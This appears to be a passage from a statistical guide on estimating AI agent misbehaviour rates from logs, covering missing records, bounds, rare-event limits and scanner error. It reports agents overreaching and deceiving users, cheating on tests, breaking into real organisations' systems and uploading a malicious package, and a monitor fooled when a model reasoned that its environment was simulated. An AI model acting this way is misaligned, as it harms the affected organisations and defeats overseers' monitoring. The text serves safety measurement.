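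A larger panel can still be skewed by who agrees to take part. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in panel in the United States. Health was the largest subject, at one conversation in ten, ahead of work. OpenAI's figure of about 30% for work-related use can also be right, because a request to fix an office spreadsheet can be about software and still be for work. The panel has 73,852 people, but the published figures cover 65,689 adults, so they would miss any harm that mainly affects teenagers.

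### From conversations to agents

The Observatory's data are chats, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to agents. Nearly all of a coding agent's sessions may be work, and a filter that keeps only work would then remove almost nothing. The main worries also differ, since a company that lets an agent run commands is more concerned about deleted files and leaked passwords than about sexual content.

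In agent logs too, a filter can remove the records in which the behaviour being studied is most common. Suppose an analyst studying programming keeps only the sessions in which the agent changed a line of code. That is a natural definition, but it drops a session in which the agent wiped a database with a single command and the user gave up. Removing incomplete runs or test traffic can have a similar effect. In each case, the analyst can report how many sessions the filter removed and calculate their incident rate separately, if they still exist.

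### Records that nobody can sample

Often nobody examines the missing records, or the analyst isn't allowed to. The table lists five ways in which agent records go missing before sampling begins. Each can make the misbehaviour rate among the remaining records too low or too high, depending on whether misbehaviour is more or less common in the missing ones.

| Missing records | The rate is too low if | The rate is too high if |
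|---|---|---|
| Business and API accounts | Companies give agents wider permissions and longer tasks | Companies restrict and supervise agents more closely |
| Users who disable telemetry | They do riskier work | They are more careful than other users |
| People who don't opt in to sharing | People hide misuse or embarrassing failures | People share mainly to complain |
| Records past their deletion date | Older versions misbehaved more | Older versions misbehaved less, or flagged records are kept longer |
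| Groups too small to publish | Unusual uses are riskier | Unusual uses are safer |

The direction of the error can also depend on the behaviour being measured. OpenAI's published data on ChatGPT messages at work exclude enterprise accounts and its coding agent, Codex, so OpenAI says they likely underrepresent business and technical use. A rate of sexual content calculated from such data would probably be too high, and a rate of destructive actions would probably be too low, because a model in an ordinary chat rarely has access to anything it could destroy.

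Telemetry is the data a program sends its maker about how people use it. GitHub's *Reconciling Copilot usage metrics across dashboards, APIs, and reports* explains that when developers turn off telemetry in the editor where they use Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, their detailed activity disappears from the dashboards and exports, but GitHub's servers may still count them as active users. Suppose a company has 1,000 active users, of whom 200 have disabled telemetry, and the logs show incidents for 40 of the other 800. Dividing by all 1,000 users gives an incident rate of 4%, but the rate among the 800 whose incidents could have been recorded is 5%. This error can only lower the rate, because it treats everyone without data as having had no incident.

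Dividing by the 800 fixes this. The gap between the two user counts also gives the company a rough measure of coverage, the share of activity that its logs include. GitHub reports Copilot's command-line tool separately and leaves it out of the editor's active-user counts, so that tool needs its own check. The editor's data can take three full days to arrive, so an apparent drop in yesterday's incidents may disappear by the end of the week.

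Safety monitors can also have gaps in coverage. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's classifiers for bioweapons content were not running on 133 million exchanges with contractors. Because the classifiers could not have flagged these exchanges, including them in the denominator of a flag rate would make dangerous requests look rarer than they were, just as counting users without telemetry does.

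Misuse rates measured from opt-in data will be too low if people withhold their worst conversations. That may happen with public links, but the 10.4% in LMSYS suggests that it doesn't always happen when people get free access to a model in exchange for their data.

Retention rules can distort a rate even when the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose a company handles 1,000 sessions a day, a scanner flags 1% of them, and the company deletes unflagged sessions after 30 days but keeps flagged ones for a year. After a year, its archive holds 29,700 unflagged sessions and 3,650 flagged ones, so about 11% of a random sample from the archive would be flagged. The analyst has to restrict the sample to the last 30 days, for which the company still has every session. Records can also be lost by accident, as many of Ben Vanik's were, and then the analyst can't use a retention rule to work out which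 days are complete.

Privacy rules that hide small groups, like the one in Anthropic's autonomy study, can also change an overall rate. Suppose 95,000 sessions fall into large groups with an incident rate of 0.5%, and 5,000 fall into small groups with a rate of 8%. The rate across the published groups would be 0.5%, but the rate across all sessions, which the publisher can still calculate, would be 0.875%.

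### Bounds for unseen traffic

When the missing records are out of reach, an analyst can still work out how much they could matter. Let s be the share of traffic that the analyst can see, r the misbehaviour rate in that part and u the unknown rate in the rest. The overall rate is

s × r + (1 − s) × u

Since u must lie between 0 and 1, the overall rate lies between s × r and s × r + (1 − s). If the analyst sees half the traffic and 1% of it contains misbehaviour, the limits are

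lowest: 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0% = 0.5%

highest: 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 100% = 50.5%

Economists call these worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds after Charles Manski, who developed them for missing data. The reasoning is the same as for the limits that Duncan and Davis derived for group totals. The distance between the bounds is always 1 − s, the unseen share, so they narrow when more of the traffic is visible but not when the sample from the visible half is larger. If 95% of the traffic were visible and the rate in it were still 1%, the range would be 0.95% to 5.95%.

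The upper limit of 50.5% assumes that every unseen session contains misbehaviour, which nobody seriously expects. To get a narrower range, the analyst has to state how many of those sessions they expect to contain it.

| Assumption about the unseen half | Overall rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% to 50.5% |
| Its rate is at least as high as in the visible half | 1% to 50.5% |
| Its rate is at most ten times as high | 0.5% to 5.5% |
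| Its rate is at most three times as high | 0.5% to 2% |
| Its rate is between a third and three times as high | 0.67% to 2% |
| Its rate is the same | 1% |

A dashboard that shows 1% for all traffic relies on the last row, usually with no note that it does. Other records can sometimes show which row is right, although the visible sessions can't. If account settings show that the agent had permission to delete files in only a tenth of the unseen sessions, at most a tenth of them can contain an unauthorised deletion, and the upper limit for deletions falls from 50.5% to 5.5%. That limit depends on the settings being accurate, which the company can check, and requires no guess about how customers behave.

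Another common approach is to weight the visible sessions so that their mix of topics matches that of the unseen ones. This assumes that sessions on the same topic have the same misbehaviour rate whether or not the analyst can see them. Suh and Chang trained a classifier to tell from the user's messages which of two datasets a conversation came from. Even after they matched the datasets on task, topic, type of follow-up and length, the classifier was right 75% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Matching on topic therefore leaves many other differences in place, which is a reason to doubt the assumption. It doesn't prove that weighting fails, because conversations can differ in wording without differing in how often something goes wrong.

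The analyst can also calculate how high the rate in the unseen half would have to be to change a decision. If a company would withdraw an agent at an overall rate of 2%, the unseen rate would have to reach 3%, three times the visible rate. People who know the missing customers can at least argue about whether 3% is plausible.

A small random sample from the unseen half gives a better estimate than any of these assumptions. If reviewers read 300 of those sessions and find misbehaviour in nine, the unseen rate is about 3%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 5.6%. The overall rate is then between about 1.3% and 3.3%, before allowing for uncertainty in the visible half. The 300 sessions have to be chosen at random, because if reviewers can read only the sessions of customers who volunteer, the sample is again opt-in data.

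Estimating a change over time requires a different assumption, that the rate in unseen sessions stayed constant. If half of sessions are visible and their rate falls from 1% to 0.8%, the overall rate then falls by 0.1 percentage points, whatever the unseen rate is. Coverage must also stay the same. Suppose 900 sessions a week have an incident rate of 0.5% and another 100, from customers with riskier work, have a rate of 5.5%. The overall rate is 1%. If those customers turn off telemetry, the rate on the dashboard falls to 0.5% even though the agent causes as many incidents as before. Plotting the share of sessions covered on the same chart would show the drop from 100% to 90% that week.

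## METR's catalogue of agent incidents and the estimation of rare events

Evidence about the worst things agents do, such as breaking into another company's systems, is usually either a list of known cases or a search that found none. A list leaves out the sessions in which nothing happened, so it can't be used on its own to calculate a rate. A search that found no cases gives a rate of zero, which is probably too low, but the number of sessions searched can still be used to put an upper limit on the rate.

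### How METR collects and grades incidents

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It covered what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without people's knowledge or consent, and plausibly had a motive to do so. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

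Part of the evidence comes from METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR adds cases as it finds them, and the figures here are based on a total of 44.

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of what models can do | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
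| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR scores each incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sealed test environment. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions, such as lying to the user. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. They run from staying within the bounds of the task, through subverting routine security or monitoring, to resisting an active investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier. For overreach, it judges how hard the same action would have been for a person, and for deception, how hard the behaviour would have been to discover reliably.

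Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

### What a list of incidents establishes

Each well-documented case proves that a behaviour occurs, and the transcript shows a safety team what to look for. METR also excluded incidents from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so nobody can dismiss the cases on that ground.

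The catalogue's figure of 25 deceptive incidents out of 44 may overstate how often misbehaviour by agents involves deception, because deceptive cases are more interesting and so more likely to be listed. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating, and listed only the 18 that seemed most interesting after a quick, informal review. If 20 of 100 cheating cases were deceptive, and reviewers picked 12 of those and six of the other 80, two-thirds of the selection would be deceptive, compared with a fifth of all the cheating.

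The catalogue is not a sound basis for ranking models either. Among the cases from Anthropic's system cards, 13 involve Mythos Preview, seven Opus 4.7 and one Opus 4.6. These numbers depend on how many incidents Anthropic found and chose to describe in detail. None of the 24 public cases comes from a Google or Meta document, but that is little evidence of how their agents behave. If people treated the catalogue as a ranking, a company could improve its place by publishing fewer incidents.

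The total also does not track events over time. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave METR's total as 44. The total stayed the same while OpenAI and Anthropic were both disclosing break-ins.

METR claims in its progress report that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. The 44 cases can't establish that this was routine. The 100 or more cheating solutions are better evidence of frequency because METR can count the attempts in its tests.

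No agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded, correctly, that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But the list can't show that such cases are rare, because an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in a system card. METR acknowledges that there may be much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

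### No incidents in 300,000 sessions

Suppose a safety team checks n independent sessions and finds no incident. If the true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300,000 sessions, the upper limit is 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the team should have expected three incidents and would have had only a 5% chance of seeing none. The true rate could be far lower. But if the company runs ten million sessions a month, finding none in 300,000 is compatible with 100 incidents a month.

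The rule assumes independent sessions. If clustering by organisation gives a design effect of 50, the 300,000 sessions are equivalent to 6,000 independent ones, and the limit rises to 3 / 6,000, or 1 in 2,000.

A faulty setup could produce a design effect of that size. Suppose the sessions come from 300 organisations with 1,000 sessions each. At organisations with the fault, the agent causes an incident in 5% of sessions, and elsewhere it never does. One faulty organisation would have about 50 incidents, so if the team finds no incidents, none of the 300 has the fault. By the rule of three, up to 1% of organisations in general could still have it, which gives an upper limit on the incident rate of 1% × 5%, or 1 in 2,000 sessions. Other patterns with the same design effect can give a lower limit, so dividing by the design effect is only an approximation.

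The team can't estimate the design effect from these sessions because they all have the same outcome, which leaves no variation to compare between and within organisations. The team could borrow a value from a related but more common event, such as commands that a safeguard blocked, and report the limit for several values. A borrowed value may still be wrong, because a fault that causes break-ins may not be spread across customers in the same way as blocked commands.

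A scanner that misses incidents raises the limit further. If it catches a share Se of them, the team should expect to find n × p × Se, and the limit becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × Se)

With independent sessions and a sensitivity of 60%, the limit is 1 in 60,000. In the faulty-setup example, random misses would hardly matter, because the scanner would have to miss all of the roughly 50 incidents. But if it missed every incident at four in ten of the faulty organisations, perhaps because it couldn't read their log format, the limit would rise from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 1,200. If it could never recognise the behaviour, 300,000 clean sessions would set no limit.

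### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic carried out a search of this kind after the Hugging Face break-in, reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Claude's prompts stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The three incidents involved six runs, because one incident included four runs against the same company. The rate was therefore about 1 in 47,000 by incident and 1 in 23,500 by run.

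The review had missed a set of transcripts, and when Anthropic scanned those in August it found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic first scanned these for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

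The four incidents involved seven runs out of 481 million, or 1 in 69 million. This is nearly 3,000 times lower than the rate by run in the original review, but not because the agents were safer. The wider search included training tasks and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and in most of those Claude had far less reason to attack anything. The smaller denominator from the original review is therefore better for estimating the risk of running another cybersecurity test.

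All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. If Anthropic had searched only other partners' tests, it could have read millions of transcripts, found no incidents and calculated a very low upper limit on the incident rate that didn't apply to the tests with the fault.

The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring about its sensitivity. However, a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic's earlier searches had already found these four, so they may be easier to find than most.

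Misses can also share a cause. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic later tested one of its offline monitors, which check records after the event, on the transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Such a monitor could miss the same behaviour in every session where a model reasons that way, and the team couldn't fix this by scanning more sessions.

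Deliberately attacking a monitor can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in a log with no recorded incidents. For the Frontier Risk Report, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, although monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempts almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

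Waiting for complaints would have been a worse way to find incidents than any of these scans, because the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by its July announcement had not noticed the break-ins.

### Reading a random sample

If a team doesn't trust its scanner, people can read sessions chosen at random. For rare incidents, this takes a great deal of reading. Suppose 20 of 300,000 sessions contain an incident and reviewers read 1% of them, or 3,000. Each incident has a 99% chance of escaping the sample, so the probability of seeing at least one is

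1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

To raise this to 95%, reviewers would have to read about 14% of the log, or nearly 42,000 sessions.

The estimated total is just as unhelpful. Each session in the sample represents 100, so the estimate is zero if reviewers find no incidents and 100 if they find one. The estimates would average 20 over many repeated samples, but no single sample can give one near 20. If reviewers find no incidents, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 sessions, or 300 incidents.

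### Oversampling suspicious sessions

Reviewers usually get a better estimate by reading a larger share of the sessions that look suspicious. Suppose a scanner flags 3,000 of 300,000 sessions as suspicious, and these contain 15 of the 20 incidents. The other 297,000 sessions contain five. The reviewers read 3,000 sessions in total, 1,500 from each group.

| Group | Sessions | Incidents | Sessions read | Weight of each |
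|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 3,000 | 15 | 1,500 | 2 |
| Other | 297,000 | 5 | 1,500 | 198 |

They are now almost certain to see an incident and should expect to find seven or eight. They can estimate the total by inverse weighting, as for length-biased samples, counting each incident as 1 divided by its session's chance of selection. An incident from the suspicious group then counts as 2 and one from the other group as 198. On average this gives the right total of 20. But there is a 97.5% chance that the sample includes none of the five incidents in the other group, and the estimate is then usually around 15. In the remaining 2.5% of samples, an incident from that group adds 198 and raises the estimate to more than 200.

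Because of those rare jumps, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 32 incidents, compared with 44 for the simple random sample. Oversampling makes incidents far easier to find but only slightly improves the estimate of how many there are. If the reviewers instead read 300 suspicious sessions and 2,700 others, the standard deviation falls to 26, but they should expect to see only one or two incidents. The right sample therefore depends on whether a team wants cases to investigate or an estimate of the incident rate.

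Capping the weight, for example at 50, would make the estimate steadier but too low on average, because the incidents that the scanner overlooks have large weights. Reporting the groups separately is clearer. Reviewers who found seven incidents among the suspicious sessions and none elsewhere could report about 14 in the suspicious group and, by the rule of three, up to about 600 in the rest. The upper limit is high because a sample of 1,500 sessions gives little information about rare incidents in a group of 297,000.

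Dividing the log by a known feature, such as task type, can also help. Anthropic did this when it looked for training episodes in which a model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its environment was simulated. It graded a sample of episodes from each family of tasks and weighted each family's result by its number of episodes. In certain computer and website tasks, the rate for Mythos 5 fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. The late-training rate for Mythos 5.1 was 0.022%. Unlike METR's 44 cases, these rates allow some comparison between models, although Anthropic cautions that the mix of training tasks had changed.

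### Whether rising counts show worse behaviour

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) counted incidents reported on X that showed signs of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer doesn't share. They also counted related behaviour, such as an agent that deleted hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop. Language models reduced 3.4 million posts to 895 with credible evidence, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents. The monthly count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the month starting in mid-October 2025 to 319 in the month ending in mid-March 2026.

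MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* turned this into a claim about how AI systems behave. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method can't reliably track changes in models' propensity to scheme, because they don't know how many times a model could have schemed but didn't.

A count of reported incidents is a product:

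reported incidents = agent use × incidents per unit of use × share that someone reports × share that meets the severity rule

If agent use grew 2.5-fold and users became twice as likely to post an incident, the count would rise fivefold without any change in the agents. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the increase, because its 95% interval is about 3.8- to 6.4-fold if the incidents are independent. Showing that use and reporting together grew less than 3.8-fold would provide evidence that something else had changed.

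The study offers two comparisons. Posts that passed its first screen, which looked for signs of misbehaviour, grew 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general grew 1.3-fold, so more complaining about AI is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But neither comparison measures how much people used agents, and several popular agent products came out during those five months. The 698 incidents are a subset of what passed the first screen, and their share of it grew from 0.21% to 0.61%, which could mean that users had learned to attach better screenshots.

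A proper test starts with usage data, such as hours of agent work, broken down by what the agent had permission to do. AI companies have these data, but researchers who collect public posts don't. In the following invented example, the company also knows what share of incidents it detects.

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 40 | 240 |
| Share detected | 20% | 50% |
| Estimated incidents | 200 | 480 |
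| Agent hours | 2 million | 6 million |
| Incidents per million hours | 100 | 80 |

Recorded incidents rose sixfold while the estimated incident rate fell by a fifth. But if the company had detected 30% of incidents in spring, the spring rate would have been 67 per million hours, and the rate would have risen by autumn. Companies rarely know their detection rate that precisely, so they should try to keep it constant.

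Detection changed considerably in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Transluce, an AI research organisation, began publishing *Incident Investigations*, which covers notable cases of agent activity on the public internet, some of them written up by volunteers. In September, the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) described a sharp increase in incidents and quoted an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. A company that starts searching its old logs will find more incidents even if its agents are improving.

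The remedy is to run one search over stored logs from both periods and date each incident by when it happened. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January but was discovered in August, so a chart by date of discovery would put it in the wrong half of the year. Shaffer Shane and colleagues kept part of their detection constant by scoring every month's posts with the same model, but they couldn't hold constant how users decided what to post.

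The severity rule also has to stay the same. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5 out of 9, the lowest score that counted, so a small change in how the scorer treats borderline posts could change the total a lot. Repeating the comparison with only the 182 incidents that scored 6 or more would show whether the increase depends on the cut-off. To compare periods using its catalogue, METR would likewise have to regrade old and new incidents with the same model and instructions, preferably with the dates hidden.

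The worst incident in one year can be more severe than the worst in the year before only because there were more incidents. If one incident in 1,000 is catastrophic, a year with 100 incidents has a 10% chance of including a catastrophe and a year with 1,000 has a 63% chance, although the average incident is no worse. A company in this position would still have good reason to act, because the expected number of catastrophes has risen tenfold.

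Some decisions don't depend on the trend in incidents. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that, at a US Senate hearing in September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley cited the accelerating number of AI-related cyber incidents when asking whether developers should be liable for the damage. But his principle, "if you break it, you pay for it", would apply even if there had been only one break-in.

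The most serious incidents may be too rare to show whether their rate has changed, even if every one is recorded. Suppose a company has one break-in in the first half of the year and three in the second, with the same amount of agent use and the same detection in both. If the underlying rate never changed, four break-ins would split at least that unevenly between the two halves, in either direction, about 63% of the time.

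## Checks for a safety monitoring pipeline

Break-ins are too rare to show a trend, so safety teams usually track something more common, such as the share of sessions that a scanner flags. Suppose the scanner flagged 2.0% of an agent's 100,000 sessions in the month before a model update and 1.5% of 150,000 in the month after. The fall is about 9.5 times its standard error, so chance can't plausibly explain it. The safety team prepares to announce that the new model misbehaves a quarter less often.

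In this invented example, the data don't support the announcement. The rate among existing customers stayed at 2.0%. The whole fall comes from 50,000 sessions by new customers, whose rate was 0.5%.

Running the same checks on every result, welcome or not, gives some protection against accepting good results that are wrong. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes twelve ways in which teams at Microsoft misread their online experiments. One is to forget Twyman's law, that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. The paper notes that people are more sceptical of surprising bad results than of surprising good ones. In one experiment, clicks on a mail button on the MSN homepage rose by 28%. The button had started opening a desktop program instead of a website, and the extra clicks probably came from confused users who kept trying it.

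### Alarms, rates and comparisons

How much checking a number needs depends on its use. One confirmed case is enough to raise an alarm about a severe event. For this use, a team needs a scanner that rarely misses such events and runs on all the traffic, and someone to read the flagged session quickly. Dubois and colleagues also say that flagging in a live product may not need formal statistics.

Estimating a rate from logs requires the most accurate data, because every kind of error matters. Comparing two versions of an agent requires less accuracy, because some errors cancel out if they affect both versions equally. The comparison fails when something else changes along with the version, such as the customers, the logging code or how easily the scanner recognises the agent's mistakes.

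Teams can draw wrong conclusions when they reuse a number for another purpose. For example, a team might set its scanner to flag more doubtful cases after a near miss. This improves the alarm, but a chart of flags will then show a rise even if the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

### The checks in order

| Check | Input | Calculation | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | The sentence the team wants to publish | Add the unit, population and period | Two readers would choose different denominators | Rewrite the sentence before analysing the data |
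| 2. Counts | Totals from two systems that should agree | Daily ratio of the totals | The ratio jumps or is impossible | Find the missing records or exclude those days |
| 3. Versions | Agent, scanner and logger version on every record | Records for each combination | Two versions change at once | Run the old scanner on new records, or split the period |
| 4. Units | Calls, sessions, users and organisations | Rate for each, with both counts | The rates disagree, or the denominator moves a lot | Find out whose activity changed |
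| 5. User mix | Sessions and flags for each customer group | Later rates with the earlier group shares | The change shrinks or reverses | Report the change within groups |
| 6. Intervals | Sessions and flags for each customer | Cluster-robust error or bootstrap of customers | The interval includes no change | Get more customers, or withhold the conclusion |
| 7. Scanner error | Human labels from each version | Rate corrected with that version's labels | Error rates differ between versions | Label more sessions from both |
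| 8. Coverage | Logged sessions and an independent total | Share logged, with bounds for the rest | Coverage changes, or the bounds allow the opposite result | Limit the claim to logged sessions |
| 9. Large customers | Sessions and flags for each customer | Result without the largest one, then the largest five | The conclusion changes | Report the results with and without them |

The order of the steps matters because an early failure can make later steps pointless. For example, a carefully calculated confidence interval is of little use if half the records are missing.

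### Claims, counts and versions

"The new model is safer" could mean that a random session in October was less likely to contain a flag than one in September, which is true in the example. It could also mean that the same customers would have had more flags with the old model, which the pooled rates can't show. Writing down the population behind each rate makes it easier to notice the difference between these two claims, because September's customers and October's aren't the same.

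Comparing totals is the quickest way to find missing records, as with Ben Vanik's February requests. A company with access to its own servers can do better. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend comparing the events a user's device sends with matching events on the server, which loses almost none. If the server records no matching events, the device can number its events so that gaps in the numbering show losses. But this method can't detect missing events at the end of a session, which in an agent's log could be from the moments just before a crash.

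The share of log records lost can also differ between versions. Skype tested a new way of delivering notifications to iPhones and saw puzzling changes in the share of calls that connected. The new method kept the app awake a few seconds longer, so it had time to send more of its stored records. This changed the metrics based on those records, while metrics from the server remained valid. An agent update that keeps the program open longer could change measured incident rates in the same way.

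The pipeline needs version labels for the agent, the scanner and the logger, because a change to any of them can change the measured rates. Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating a scanner whenever its underlying model changes. If another company supplies that model, the company may change it without notice, and the team's version label will then be wrong.

Yitao Li's *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a way to detect changes in the judge. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside some records with human labels, called anchors. The current judge then rescores one anchor at regular intervals. The anchors and their labels never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge.

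The usual way to watch this gap is to repeat a z-test on the latest scores whenever a new one arrives. Li found that this raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, because every new test is another chance to be wrong. Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has become harsher. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

1 + λ × (original average gap − latest gap)

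where λ is the size of the bet, which can depend only on earlier scores. If the judge hasn't changed, the expected stake stays at 1. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α to at most α. For one such bet, a team that waits for a stake of 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, no matter how often it looks. Li also bets in the opposite direction and on several scoring criteria, with a higher threshold to allow for the extra chances.

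When Li replaced the judge with a newer Gemini model, the method attributed the change in scores to the judge in all 60 runs. With a stricter scoring prompt, it attributed the change correctly in 110 of 120 runs. These tests used chat replies and summaries, so the method's performance on long agent sessions is unknown.

### Units and the mix of customers

A percentage is easier to interpret with its numerator and denominator beside it. When Microsoft moved a block of links higher on the MSN homepage, the block's average click rate fell by 40%. Dmitriev and colleagues explain that clicks rose by 74%, but views rose by 200%. In the model-update example, flagged sessions rose from 2,000 to 2,250 while all sessions rose by half. On seeing those counts, the team should ask who the extra sessions came from.

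Calculating the rate in other units may not reveal the problem. If every customer has 1,000 sessions of equal length, and each flagged session has one flagged call, the rate per call and the average over customers also fall by a quarter. Dmitriev and colleagues prefer to average each user's ratio because heavy users then distort the result less. That average isn't suitable for forecasting total incidents, however.

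Holding the mix of customers fixed does reveal the problem. Let w be each group's share of sessions and r its flagged rate. The total change splits into two parts:

change = Σ w(before) × [r(after) − r(before)] + Σ [w(after) − w(before)] × r(after)

The first sum is the change within groups and the second is the effect of the changing mix. New customers have no weight in the first sum, because they had no sessions before the update. The result is

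change = 1 × (2.0% − 2.0%) + (2/3 − 1) × 2.0% + (1/3 − 0) × 0.5% = 0 − 0.5 percentage points

So the change in mix accounts for the entire fall. This doesn't show how the update affected new customers, who might have had a rate of 0.5% or 1% with the old model. Measuring that effect would require a comparison in which some new customers still use the old model.

The groups must be defined by something the update can't change, such as the date a customer signed up. In a Bing experiment, sessions per user rose among people who had seen a certain kind of extra link and among those who hadn't, but didn't change overall. The experiment had moved some people from the first group to the second. They were less active than the rest of the first group and more active than the second, so both averages rose. Grouping agent sessions by length or approval setting could produce the same misleading result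 if the new model affects either one.

An average can also stay stable while groups change in opposite directions. If the rate rose from 2% to 3% in half of the existing sessions and fell from 2% to 1% in the other half, the overall rate would still be 2.0%. A few groups chosen in advance, such as countries or types of work, are worth checking separately. Searching ever smaller groups until one shows a change is much less useful, because about one in 20 unaffected groups will show a statistically significant change at the usual 5% level by chance.

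### Intervals and scanner errors

The clustered-data methods in METR's transcript study give the right margin of error here but don't identify the cause of the fall. With a design effect of 10, z drops from 9.5 to 3.0, which is still significant. With a design effect of 25, it drops to 1.9, and the team might dismiss the fall as chance even though new customers caused it.

Confidence intervals are more useful for checking the claim that existing customers had no change. If sessions were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.12 percentage points either way. If clustering multiplies the variance of this comparison by 10, the interval widens to 0.39 points either way. The team can then rule out a half-point improvement among existing customers, but not one of 0.3 points. Dmitriev and colleagues describe an MSN experiment in which page views rose by 0.5%, which was not statistically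 significant. The experiment could not show that page views had stayed the same, because a change had to be at least 7.8% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Correcting for scanner error can make the false improvement look larger. Suppose that, for both versions, the scanner catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless sessions. The Rogan–Gladen correction changes the two rates from 2.0% and 1.5% to 1.8% and 1.2%, so the fall grows from 25% to 31%.

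The scanner's errors may also differ between versions of the agent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) measured this using 35 public entries to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs and automated tests check the fixes. Three language models judged the same fixes without seeing the test results. Depending on the judge, the median agent had between 40% and 66% of its failed fixes accepted. The judges tended to accept failed fixes more often from agents with higher success rates, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 after allowing for differences between tasks.

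A team might label records from the old version and reuse those error rates to correct the new version's score. Li tried this on 20 pairs of versions. The average error in the comparison was 3.8 percentage points without the correction and 19.5 with it. The reason is that the correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1:

error after correction = effect of changed error rates / (Se + Sp − 1)

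GPT-5 mini typically accepted 87% of working fixes and 66% of failed ones. The correction divides by the difference between these rates, about 0.21, so it multiplies the effect of any change in the model's error rates by nearly five.

Uncorrected judges ranked the agents roughly correctly, and none confidently rated a significantly better version as worse. Their main fault was overconfidence. In 8 of the 60 comparisons (20 pairs with three judges each), a judge found a significant improvement where the tests did not. After one upgrade from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate fell by 0.4 points, but two judges reported gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

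Yitao Li's anchors can't detect this problem, because they contain no work by the new agent. Jiapeng Li recommends an audit that labels both versions' work on the same tasks. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's scores narrowed the interval by only 5%, so the labels provided nearly all the information. Customers rarely give the same task to both versions of a deployed agent, so a safety team would usually have to label separate random samples. These samples need to be larger, because differences in task difficulty no longer cancel out.

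### Coverage and large customers

Coverage is complete in the model-update example, so it gives no warning. In a real log, the team should calculate coverage separately for each version. Gupchup, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2018), in *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss*, argue that lost records can weaken an experiment and lead to wrong conclusions. If 98% of the old version's sessions reach the log but only 90% of the new version's do, the missing sessions could easily explain a half-point difference.

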